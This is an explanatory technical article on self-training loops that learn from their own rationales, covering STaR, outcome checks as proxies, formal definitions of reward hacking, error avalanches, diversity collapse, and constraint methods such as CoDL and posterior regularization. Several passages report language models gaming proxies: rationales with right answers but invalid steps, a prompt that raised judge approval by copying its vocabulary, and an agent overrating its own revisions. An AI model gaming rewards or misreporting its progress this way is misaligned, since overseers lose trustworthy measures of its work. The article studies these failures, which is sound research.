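# Constraints on self-generated explanations in self-training: methods and evidence against reward hacking

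## Self-training on explanations and reward hacking

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. A spam filter might start from a few hundred labeled emails, predict the labels of a million more, and train on those predictions. The idea dates from the 1960s. As *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) points out, it has produced state-of-the-art results from unlabeled data but has also failed catastrophically.

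With language models, these outputs are often explanations. Asked how many legs three dogs have, a model might write that a dog has four legs and that three times four is twelve before answering 12. This written reasoning is called a *rationale* (also an explanation or chain of thought). Most question sets include answers but no rationales, so the rationale is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses but that the training data do not label. The topic of each story in an unsorted newspaper archive is another latent variable.

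In a *self-training loop*, a model produces outputs, a rule selects or rewards some of them, the model trains on the result, and the updated model starts again. For example, a model might write ten programs per exercise, keep those that pass the tests, and train on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the rule in its definition of self-improvement, under which a system improves itself only relative to some evaluator that determines what "better" means.

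### One round of STaR

The classic loop for rationales is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning without a large, expensive set of human-written rationales. They took GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, plus a dataset of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples. One round goes like this:

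1. Put the worked examples in front of each question, so that the model imitates them and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the known one. Keep the rationale if they match and discard it if they don't.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads there. If the new attempt ends at the right answer, store it without the hint, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
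4. Fine-tune (that is, train further) the original GPT-J on everything kept, and begin the next round with the resulting model.

Each round restarts from the original weights to avoid overfitting, and the rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Without step 3, the model would eventually stop improving, because questions it never solves contribute nothing to training. Step 3's effect was clear on addition. Without hints, the model had to get good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

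After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on addition, against 76.3% for a baseline trained without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, it reached 72.5%. GPT-J trained to give answers directly got 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger, also trained on answers alone, got 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, which is low by current standards but nearly double the 5.8% for direct answering. The hints accounted for 3.7 points of the CommonsenseQA score and 0.6 points of the GSM8K score.

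These numbers all measure final answers, and there is less evidence about the rationales themselves. Zelikman and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rank explanations for questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one (p = .039). They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, by a wider margin. The researchers sensibly took this as a sign that it is hard to get good rationales from people.

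The main limitation here, which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge, is that tasks that are easy to guess yield many poor rationales. Random guessing is right about 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA, crude word association about 30%, and a coin flip on yes-or-no questions half the time. Every lucky guess adds its rationale to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues leave how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem.

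The paper's appendix collects rationales that reached the right answer despite flawed reasoning. One question asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel ran home. The model observes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". Another example comes from runs in which the training data included examples with hints. The question asks where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale explains that people wait for flights at an airport, but the model then gives the hinted answer, "train station". Sampling more randomly to get more candidate rationales made right answers with wrong reasoning more common, and on addition the written working gradually became nonsense.

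### Right answers from wrong steps

STaR's filter is an *outcome check*, a test of only the final answer, which it compares with an answer key. It is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *oversight goal*, what the people supervising the training want the model to learn. That goal presumably includes sound reasoning, which the filter doesn't test.

Here is an invented problem where the two come apart. A bus carries 50 passengers. At a stop 12 get off and 7 get on. How many are on the bus now? The correct answer is 45. Suppose the model writes:

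> 50 − 12 = 28
> 28 + 7 = 45

Both lines are wrong. In the first, the model borrowed a ten twice, so its result is ten too low (it should be 38). In the second, it carried a ten twice, making the result ten too high (28 + 7 is 35). The errors cancel, so the final answer matches the answer key and the rationale goes into the training set as an example of good work. The model will get the answer wrong when a problem triggers only one of these habits. If only one passenger gets on, for example, the second sum needs no carrying, and the same habits give 28 + 1 = 29 instead of 39.

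Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define a "flawed positive" as an output with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Across three models on competition-style mathematics, they found that 20% to 40% of correct outputs were flawed positives. The range is rough because another language model judged the outputs, and they note that several such judges flag trivial issues like unsimplified fractions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws into six types, including the "miracle step", where the solution jumps to a crucial result that nothing before it supports.

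An outcome check, which discards solutions with wrong answers, still removes most of the worst reasoning, but a self-training loop then trains on the defects that remain. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in one model's solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, of which 2.31 were fatal to the argument, while those with right answers averaged 0.99, of which 0.17 were fatal.

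### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without achieving the oversight goal, or while harming it. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups, which score points, instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call a way of behaving a policy, written π, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be its average score under two reward functions, say the proxy and the true one. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

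J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 despite doing twice as much good, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

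The main theorem shows that once policies may mix actions in any proportions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a target. But the definition of hackable only requires that a harmful policy change exist, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for roughly this reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a starting point. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some initial policy, and hacking occurs when optimization breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition fits self-training well, because matching answers do correlate with better reasoning in the model's early outputs, which is why anyone selects on them.

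*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in language models as a compression problem. An evaluator gives many different outputs the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same last line can earn the same reward. Training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

In practice nobody can observe the true reward, so people look for indirect signs of hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes checking whether the proxy rises while an independent assessment of the task falls. Wahi also warns that hacking can leave quality unchanged. In a production case that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying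 defects hadn't changed.

Is the bus problem reward hacking, then? A single flawed rationale that slips through is a measurement error. It becomes hacking if training raises the share of matching answers by producing more rationales like it. The best available numbers here are ambiguous. When Ding and colleagues trained a model with an outcome check, accuracy rose steadily and the flawed share of correct outputs stayed near 30%. A constant share of a growing total means that sound solutions became more frequent too. The outcome check failed to clean up the reasoning, but these figures don't show unsound reasoning crowding out the sound kind. (Ding and colleagues also tried penalizing the flawed outputs, with good results.)

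### Three ways for the loop to fail

Self-training loops also break down for reasons that have little to do with reward hacking. The different failures are easy to confuse because, from the outside, they all look like a model getting worse.

The simplest problem is that errors accumulate. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small models on easy puzzles, then had each model label slightly harder ones to train on in the next round, without an answer key. This worked well on some tasks. A model that could add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, learned to add 100-digit ones this way. On multiplication and mazes, the process collapsed unless the researchers filtered the labels, because mistakes at one level of difficulty degraded the labels at the next. They call this an error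 avalanche. A model's accuracy on the sums it had mislabeled also fell further as the rounds went on.

This kind of failure depends heavily on the quality of the starting model. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models find routes through increasingly large grids by joining their own routes through single rooms. After twelve rounds, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. Neither model had a score to exploit, but both copied their mistakes along with their successes.

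A loop can also lose variety, even when every answer it keeps is correct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several models through successive stages of training. In one model, reinforcement learning with an outcome check removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, as probability became concentrated on the most common correct strategy. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar narrowing under supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training STaR uses. This loss limits later rounds of a loop, which can only select from what the model still produces.

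Not all studies find this loss of variety. The usual test compares pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If variety has collapsed, pass@1 should rise while pass@k falls. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent sign of this pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning. Studies may disagree partly because of how they measure variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with plain fine-tuning on correct samples. GRPO's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording, based on only two training runs per method, but pass@32 did not distinguish the methods. A steady pass@k is therefore weak evidence that variety has survived.

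Reward hacking means exploiting the scoring rule, so that the score holds steady or rises while the quality it is meant to measure does not. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model's own majority vote served as the reward, the reward jumped as accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Exploitation and a loss of variety can also appear in the same run. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that the questions written by R-Zero, a system that generates its own practice questions, became less varied and longer over training. Extra words inflate a question's measured diversity and apparent difficulty without making it harder.

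In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a model practiced competitive programming with a pass-or-fail reward. Its pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Lin attributes the crash to the model narrowing around brittle patterns, which is closer to loss of variety than to reward hacking. A model that had learned to exploit its scoring rule would have kept its pass rate high, since that was what the training optimized. This trajectory comes from a single run, but shorter runs showed the same rise and fall across several seeds and two model sizes.

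Telling these cases apart requires a second measurement that was not used in training, and the model's own assessment can't serve as that measurement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent revise its work repeatedly, without weight updates, and assess each time whether the change was an improvement. The agent rated the change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of them.

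### Restricting the rationale

The bus solution had a correct answer but a faulty rationale, so checking the answer more strictly would not have exposed the fault. The natural remedy is to restrict the rationale itself. A supervisor could require every step to be valid, which would rule out both lines of the bus solution. Other restrictions might limit the length of the reasoning, keep it from settling into a single pattern, or require it to follow rules that people have approved.

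Restrictions like these may not keep a self-training loop aimed at the oversight goal, because each one needs its own measurement, such as a count of invalid steps or words, and that measurement is another proxy. R-Zero's padded questions show how training can inflate a measure of variety while actual variety declines. A restriction helps only if it prevents more bad reasoning than it encourages, and accuracy on final answers can't show whether it does.

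## How constraint-driven learning corrects a model that labels its own data

Researchers were restricting what self-training loops could learn from long before language models wrote rationales. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) did this with a method they called constraint-driven learning (CoDL). Their main task was to split bibliography entries into fields. A program had to assign each word to the author, the title, the date or one of ten other fields. They had 500 hand-labeled citations and several thousand unlabeled ones, whose field labels were the latent variable.

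Chang and colleagues used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which chooses a label for each word using only the word itself and the label before it. An HMM is quick to train, but it can't represent facts about a whole citation, such as that each field appears at most once. They turned eleven facts that people know about citations into rules, some about the whole citation (it starts with an author or an editor) and some about single words ("pp." marks page numbers). They wrote fourteen rules for a second task, labeling details such as rent and size in Craigslist apartment ads.

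### A citation that one rule repairs

The paper's example is the entry for a PhD thesis on the C programming language. The right-hand column below shows the output of an HMM trained on 30 labeled citations.

| Field | Correct labeling | HMM's labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lars Ole Andersen . | Lars Ole Andersen . Program analysis and |
| Title | Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language . | specialization for the |
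| Editor | (none) | C |
| Book title | (none) | programming language |
| Tech report | PhD thesis , | . PhD thesis , |
| Institution | DIKU , University of Copenhagen , | DIKU , University of Copenhagen , May |
| Date | May 1994 . | 1994 . |

The HMM puts the fields in a plausible order, and most of them contain plausible words. But it splits the title into pieces and labels the letter C as an editor. If the program trained on this labeling, it would learn that phrases like "Program analysis and" appear in authors' names.

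One of the eleven rules is that fields change only at punctuation marks. Every field in the correct labeling ends with a period or a comma, but five of the six field changes in the HMM's labeling come after an ordinary word ("and", "the", "C", "language" and "May"). When Chang and colleagues imposed the rule, the HMM produced the correct labeling with the same parameters. The model already had enough information to label the citation correctly once the rule removed the wrong answers that had been outscoring the correct one. The program can now train on a good example.

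### The scoring formula

CoDL turns the rules into penalties. For a citation x, the program looks for the labeling y with the highest value of

λ·F(x, y) − Σᵢ ρᵢ d(y, 1_Cᵢ(x))

The first term is the HMM's own score, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the citation with that labeling. F(x, y) counts things like how often a title word follows another title word, and λ holds the model's parameters, one weight for each count. (Other work on constraints often uses λ for a *multiplier*, the weight that sets how strongly a constraint pushes. In this formula ρ plays that role.)

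The second term adds up the penalties. 1_Cᵢ(x) is the set of labelings of x that obey rule i, d is the distance from y to that set, and ρᵢ is the penalty per unit of distance. For citations, Chang and colleagues set every ρ to −log 10⁻⁴, so each violation counts the same as making the labeling 10,000 times less probable. The five violations in the thesis example together count the same as making it 10²⁰ times less probable, while the correct labeling gets no penalty for that rule.

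The distance is a *constraint feature*, a number that the method computes from the input and the latent variable and restricts. Ideally, it would be the smallest number of labels that must change to satisfy the rule. Suppose four words with no punctuation between them are labeled author, author, date, date. Two labels must change, so the distance is 2. Computing this exactly can be slow, so the program reads from left to right and counts the words at which the rule breaks. Here it counts 1, because the field changes illegally only once, from author to date.

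This shortcut doesn't suit some rules, such as the rule that a title must appear somewhere. If the program penalized a partly finished labeling for each word before the title appeared, the labeling with the lowest penalty would put the title as early as possible, regardless of where it really was. Chang and colleagues therefore made the penalty for such rules all-or-nothing.

### The training loop

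CoDL puts this formula inside a self-training loop:

1. Train the HMM on the few labeled citations, ignoring the rules. Call its parameters λ₀.
2. For each unlabeled citation, search for the labelings that score highest under the formula, and keep the K best.
3. Train a new HMM on all of these labelings as though they were correct. If T is the collection of self-labeled citations, call the new parameters learn(T).
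4. Mix the new parameters with the original ones: λ = γλ₀ + (1 − γ)·learn(T), where γ is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the mixed model and label the whole pool again.

The rules apply only in step 2, so they influence the new model only through the examples it trains on. Step 3 is ordinary training, so it takes less compute than it would if the rules applied there too.

Keeping several labelings guards against arbitrary repairs. Suppose the labels are 11101000 and a rule requires all the ones to come before all the zeros. Changing one label to satisfy the rule gives either 11111000 or 11100000, and the rule favors neither. A loop that kept only one might train on the wrong repair. In practice, keeping 50 labelings instead of one changed accuracy on citations by only 1.8 points at most, and usually by less than one. A longer follow-up, *Structured learning with constrained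 conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012), kept only the best labeling.

Step 4 pulls the model back toward the supervised model λ₀, which was trained on human labels, by mixing in a fixed share of λ₀ each round, however bad the self-labeled data are. STaR also returns to its original weights every round, but only to start training from them, so nothing keeps the trained model near them.

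It is unclear how strong the anchor was. The 2007 paper gives γ as 0.1, which under the formula gives the supervised model a tenth of the weight. The 2012 article has the same formula with γ at 0.9, though it notes that 0.9 isn't the best value with only five labels. The setting may have changed, or one of the numbers may follow the opposite convention.

### Separating the anchor from the constraints

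Chang and colleagues trained on 5 to 300 labeled citations and ran the loop for five rounds on 1,000 unlabeled ones. They measured the share of words labeled correctly in 100 unseen citations, averaged over five runs. The table shows four versions of the method, all tested with the rules switched off, so any benefit from the rules had to come through training. The version in the last column keeps only the best labeling of each citation.

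| Labeled citations | Supervised model | Plain self-labeling | With mixing | With mixing and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 63.6% | 70.6% |
| 20 | 70.1% | 72.4% | 75.0% | 79.6% |
| 300 | 86.1% | 80.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% |

With 300 labels, the supervised model was already fairly good, and plain self-labeling lowered its score by 5.4 points. Mixing raised the score by 6.4 points, to slightly above the supervised model's, and constraints added another 1.1. Mixing therefore accounted for about 85% of the improvement over plain self-labeling, so it would be misleading to cite this row as a case where constraints fixed self-training that was failing.

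The constraints contributed far more when labels were scarce. With 20 labels, mixing added 2.6 points and constraints added 4.6. With five labels, mixing added 2.7 and constraints added 7.0. Plain self-labeling was already helping in those cases, so the constraints helped by supplying knowledge that the model had too few examples to learn, rather than by repairing damage from self-labeling.

This split depends on the order in which Chang and colleagues added the two parts. They never ran the constraints without the mixing, and constraints alone might have prevented some of the damage that the anchor appears to prevent in the table.

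The anchor was also less dependable than the citation results suggest. On the apartment ads, mixing lowered the accuracy of plain self-labeling at every size from 5 to 25 labels. With 20 labels, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 72.0%, and adding constraints then raised it to 74.5%. This may be partly because the anchor depends on a model trained on only a few ads, which isn't very good. That can't be the only reason, though, because mixing helped on citations even with five labels.

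*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2012) used the same citation data and rules with a stronger model that could use word endings, lists of known author names and neighboring words. It also replaced CoDL's penalties with constraints on averages. Without unlabeled data, the model scored 62.2%, 79.8% and 94.0% with 5, 20 and 300 labels. Adding the constraints and the unlabeled pool raised these scores to 74.6%, 85.1% and 94.8%. The gain shrank from 12.4 points with 5 labels to 0.8 with 300, the same pattern as in CoDL.

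Bellare and colleagues' method beat CoDL's published scores by 3.6 to 6.6 points, but much of that advantage came from a better model. With 300 labels, the model was well ahead of CoDL before any constraints were added. Bellare and colleagues also object that CoDL commits to particular labelings instead of tracking its uncertainty, and that someone has to set the penalties by hand.

### Rules in training and rules at prediction time

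A simpler way to use a rule is to leave training unchanged and apply the rule when the finished model labels something new. When Chang and colleagues did this with the supervised HMM trained on 300 labels, its score rose from 86.1% to 92.5%, compared with 88.2% when they used the rules in training but not at test time. With 20 labels, using the rules only at test time gave 81.1%, against 79.6% for using them only in training. Using them only in training was better only with five labels, at 70.6% against 66.6%.

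Using the rules in both places worked best for every labeled set size. With 20 labeled citations it reached 86.1%, the same as the supervised model with 300 and no rules. *Structured Prediction with Indirect Supervision* (Chang, 2011) describes constraints as a form of supervision for this reason. A rule narrows the set of candidate labelings without revealing the correct one, and writing eleven rules is less work than labeling 280 more citations. The comparison slightly overstates the rules' benefit, since the model with 300 labeled citations does much better when it can use them too.

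In the 2012 article, Chang and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from examples that follow the rules. They used their best system, which was 94.5% accurate with the rules on, to label the 1,000 citations in the pool. They then added these to the 300 human-labeled citations and trained an ordinary HMM on all 1,300. Without the rules at test time, this HMM was only 88.2% accurate. Even an HMM trained on the test citations labeled only 95.6% of their words correctly without the rules, compared with 99.2% with them.

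So a model can train on a thousand examples that follow a rule and still break the rule afterward. This happened here because each label in an HMM depends directly only on the label before it, a limit that language models don't share. But the experiment is still a good reason not to infer what a model has learned from the quality of the examples that passed a filter.

### Hard and soft constraints

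A *hard* constraint excludes every labeling that breaks it, which is equivalent to setting ρ to infinity. A *soft* constraint adds a finite penalty, so a labeling that breaks the rule can still be chosen if the model's own score for it is high enough. In 2007, Chang and colleagues compared the two on the apartment ads, using a supervised model with 100 labels and no self-labeling. Accuracy was 76.3% with no constraints, 78.7% with hard ones and 80.6% with soft ones. The soft penalty was mild, equivalent to making a labeling ten times less probable for each violation.

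Soft constraints worked better than hard ones mainly because the rules have exceptions. In most ads, the field changes only at punctuation or a line break, but in some it changes elsewhere. For those ads, a hard rule excludes the correct labeling and forces the program to choose a wrong one. Self-training then uses the wrong labeling as a training example, so the model would learn to apply the rule even where it doesn't hold.

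Constraints guide labeling better when they are soft and also penalize each violation separately. Suppose the correct labeling of an ad breaks the punctuation rule once. Under an all-or-nothing penalty, it receives the same penalty as every other labeling with at least one violation. Further violations add nothing to the penalty, so the rule gives no guidance about the rest of the ad. If each violation adds to the penalty, the program can accept the one that the correct labeling requires and still avoid others.

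The 2012 article repeats the comparison within the self-training loop and also applies the constraints at test time. With 300 labeled citations, soft constraints scored 94.3% and hard constraints 92.8%. With 100 labeled ads, the scores were 82.0% and 79.6%, and soft constraints led on ads at every training-set size. With few labeled citations, the two methods differed little. Hard constraints were half a point ahead with five labeled citations and tied with soft constraints at 20.

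The two papers set the penalties differently. In 2007, Chang and colleagues chose one penalty per task on a development set (labeled examples set aside for tuning) and then kept it fixed. They didn't want the data to "brush away" what they knew. In 2012 they estimated a penalty for each rule from how often correct labels break it. If P is the share of words at which a violation occurs, then

ρ = −log(P / (1 − P))

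A rule that correct labels break at one word in a thousand gets a penalty of about 6.9, and one that they break at one word in ten gets about 2.2. This is better than guessing the penalties, because rules with more exceptions automatically get smaller ones. However, the loop also re-estimates the penalties from its own labelings every round. Those labelings presumably contain too few violations, because the penalties discourage violations, so the penalties should drift too high. The anchor limits this drift, because step 4 mixes the penalties along with the other parameters.

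Some rules also helped much more than others. With five labeled citations, self-training scored 64.6% without any rules and 77.7% with all twelve rules in the 2012 version. The punctuation rule alone raised the score to 71.2%, providing half of the total gain. The rule about four-digit years added 2.2 points, and most of the others added less than half a point each. The rule that a citation starts with an author or editor made no measurable difference.

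### Errors that the rules permit

More rounds of self-training don't necessarily help. In the 2012 experiments with five labels, Chang and colleagues also ran expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method that weighs all possible labelings by their probability instead of picking the best. Its accuracy fell with more rounds. EM adjusts the model to make the unlabeled text as probable as possible, which is only a proxy for labeling accuracy. A model can get better at predicting which words appear in citations while getting worse at identifying which are titles. CoDL did better than both EM and the same loop without constraints.

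Five rounds on one thousand citations is an easy test, though. In *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) ran a larger loop that did not mix in old parameters. Their program started with 10 to 20 examples of each of several categories, such as cities and athletes, and searched text from a crawl of 200 million web pages for more. Each round, it used known examples to find phrases typical of a category ("mayor of ...") and used those phrases to find new examples, which then counted as known.

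Carlson and colleagues used constraints that tied the categories together. If Boston is a city, it can't be a scientist, so a phrase that picks out Boston probably doesn't pick out scientists. And if the program decides that X runs Y, then X must be a person and Y a company. They ran the loop for 15 rounds with all the constraints, then again with one kind weakened or removed. A judge who didn't know which run an item came from checked 30 items from each category and relation.

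| Version of the loop | Correct after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| No sharing of new examples between categories | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| No checks that relations join the right types | 74% | 68% | 62% |

The gap between the full version and the version without sharing grew from 6 points to 20. The constraints were keeping errors from compounding, an effect that would barely have been visible after a single round of training.

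Some categories went wrong even with every constraint on. The program collected 1,637 "countries", including the Baltic Republics and the Bayfield Peninsula, and only 40% of those sampled were correct. Its list of hobbies turned into a list of plural nouns after it accepted the phrase "the types of ..." as a sign of a hobby. Economic sectors drifted into academic subjects such as behavioral science. The constraints did little to rule out these mistakes. A peninsula isn't a person, a company or a sport, so calling it a country contradicted nothing else the program had learned. Carlson and colleagues expected that adding more categories would help, by giving mistakes more categories to conflict with.

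### Rules about the labels people wanted

The drift in Carlson's experiment was accidental and depended on which phrases turned up. Nothing in these systems was searching for loopholes. CoDL also had the advantage that its rules described what people wanted. A citation can satisfy all eleven rules and still be labeled incorrectly, but correct labeling is mostly a matter of putting years in the date field and ending titles at punctuation marks.

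Chang and colleagues also had citations with known labels that weren't used in training. Testing on these showed that plain self-labeling with 300 labels caused a 5.4-point drop, which the loop's own score couldn't have revealed.

Both advantages are weaker for rationales. Fixed checks can catch some invalid steps, but a length limit does not directly test whether the reasoning is sound. A problem rarely has a single correct rationale to hold out for comparison, so existing labels usually cover only the final answer.

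## The mathematics of constraining hidden variables on average

With CoDL, people choose a penalty for breaking a rule and then find out how often the model still breaks it. With posterior regularization, they choose how often the model may break the rule on average, and an algorithm finds the penalty that enforces that limit. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory and applies it to translation, parsing and part-of-speech tagging.

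Posterior regularization is named after the *posterior*, the probabilities of a latent variable's values given the observed data. For a sentence with unknown parts of speech, the posterior gives the probability of each possible tagging, given the words. "Regularization" is the general term for adding something to a training objective to steer what the model learns.

### Hidden variables in the wrong role

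Making the observed data as probable as possible doesn't guarantee that latent variables take on their intended meaning. Expectation-maximization (EM) showed this on citations, where its accuracy fell.

Word alignment shows how this happens. Translation systems of the time learned from pairs of translated sentences and had to match the words in each pair. Nobody had labeled the matches, so they were latent variables. The model learned them by learning to predict each French sentence from its English counterpart.

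Suppose the English sentence contains "schism", which appears only a few times in the collection. The model has to divide each English word's translation probability among all the French words it links to that word, and a rare word has fewer French candidates than a common one. The model can therefore link "schism" to four or five unrelated French words, which makes this sentence more probable and barely lowers the probability of the others. Researchers call this the garbage collector effect, because rare words collect the French words that the model can't otherwise account for.

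Ganchev and colleagues fixed this by changing how the model learns, leaving the model itself alone. The more obvious fix, building in a rule that each word translates as at most one word, would require adding up the probabilities of all one-to-one matchings between two sentences, and no efficient way to do that is known.

### Expectation-maximization

They started from EM, which alternates between two steps:

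1. In the E-step, the model uses its current parameters to calculate the posterior over the hidden values.
2. In the M-step, it treats those probabilities as fractional labels and refits its parameters. If "bark" has a 30% chance of being a verb in some sentence, it counts as 0.3 of a verb.

To see where a constraint could enter this loop, call the observed data x, the hidden values z and the model's parameters θ. Let L(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data, and let q be any distribution over the hidden values. EM can then be written as climbing a single function:

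F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(z|x))

The last term is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

The KL divergence between q and p is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The E-step sets q to the posterior under the current θ, which is the best choice because it makes the KL term zero. The M-step then finds the best θ for that q.

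### The allowed set

Posterior regularization restricts which q the E-step may pick. Let φ(x, z) be a constraint feature, such as the number of times an English word is linked to a French one, and let b be a bound on its average. The allowed set is

Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, z)] ≤ b }

where E_q means the average under q. There can be many features at once, each with its own bound. A requirement for at least some amount of a thing also fits this form if φ counts it negatively. For example, to require at least one verb per sentence on average, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1.

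The training objective becomes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min_{q ∈ Q} KL(q ‖ p_θ(z|x))

The objective rewards the model for predicting the data and penalizes it for the distance between its posterior and the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraints. The penalty is zero if the posterior already satisfies them.

The objective is undefined when no distribution satisfies every constraint. Ganchev and colleagues handle this case with slack, an amount by which the averages may exceed their bounds. Users can either cap the total slack at ε or allow any amount and penalize each unit by σ. For every cap, some value of σ yields the same trained model, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

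### Finding the closest allowed distribution

Replacing the posterior with the closest member of Q is called *projection*. The solution has a simple form that can be derived with calculus, even though q must assign a probability to every possible tagging, and a 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags per word has about 4 × 10²⁴ taggings.

Take a single constraint with no slack. Introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the bound and another, γ, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. (In the CoDL formula λ stood for the model's parameters, but from here on it is always a multiplier.) Setting the derivative with respect to each q(z) to zero gives

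log q(z) + 1 − log p(z|x) + λφ(x, z) + γ = 0

and solving for q(z) gives

q*(z) = p(z|x) exp(−λφ(x, z)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of the numerator over all z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each value keeps its original probability except for a discount that depends only on its constraint feature. Taking logarithms gives the model's score minus a penalty, as in CoDL.

It remains to find λ, by solving what is known as the dual problem:

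maximize −bλ − log Z(λ) over λ ≥ 0

The slope of this function is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which the average exceeds its bound. If q breaks the rule too often, the slope is positive and λ should rise. If q breaks it less often than the bound allows, λ should fall, though never below zero. Capping the slack at ε subtracts a term proportional to ε and the size of λ from the dual. A penalty of σ per unit of slack limits λ to at most σ.

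The dual has one unknown per constraint instead of one per tagging, but solving it still requires calculating Z(λ), a sum over all the taggings. This is easy when φ is a sum over the same small pieces that the model uses. For example, the number of verbs in a sentence is a sum over words, so the projected distribution is another hidden Markov model in which every verb tag gets an extra factor of e^λ. The algorithm used for the original model therefore works for this one too.

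The drawback is that a constraint on the average can hold even when some taggings violate it. A distribution that gives half its probability to taggings with two verbs and half to taggings with none has one verb on average, so it satisfies the constraint. A feature that equals 1 when the sentence has no verb would prevent this, but it isn't a sum over words, so the model would have to keep track of whether a verb had already appeared.

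Free text has no such structure. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) applied the idea to written principles that guide a model's revisions of its own answers. It replaced the projection with clustering, which groups sampled principles by meaning and keeps one representative of each group. This shortens the list of principles, but there is no multiplier to enforce a stated bound.

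### A worked projection

In a simple example, the model allows only four taggings of the sentence "Dogs bark". The feature φ is 1 if a tagging has no verb and 0 if it has one. This all-or-nothing feature isn't a problem here because the sentence is short enough to list every tagging. The model puts 0.6 of its probability on taggings without a verb, and the bound b is 0.2.

| Tagging | Has a verb? | Model's probability | After projection |
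|---|---|---|---|
| noun, noun | no | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| adjective, noun | no | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| noun, verb | yes | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| verb, noun | yes | 0.10 | 0.200 |

The discount applies only to the first two rows. Their total after projection must equal the bound:

0.6e^(−λ) / (0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4) = 0.2

This gives e^(−λ) = 1/6, so λ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The projection divides the probability of each verbless tagging by six and then scales everything up so that the total is 1 again. The KL divergence is

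0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.33 nats

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

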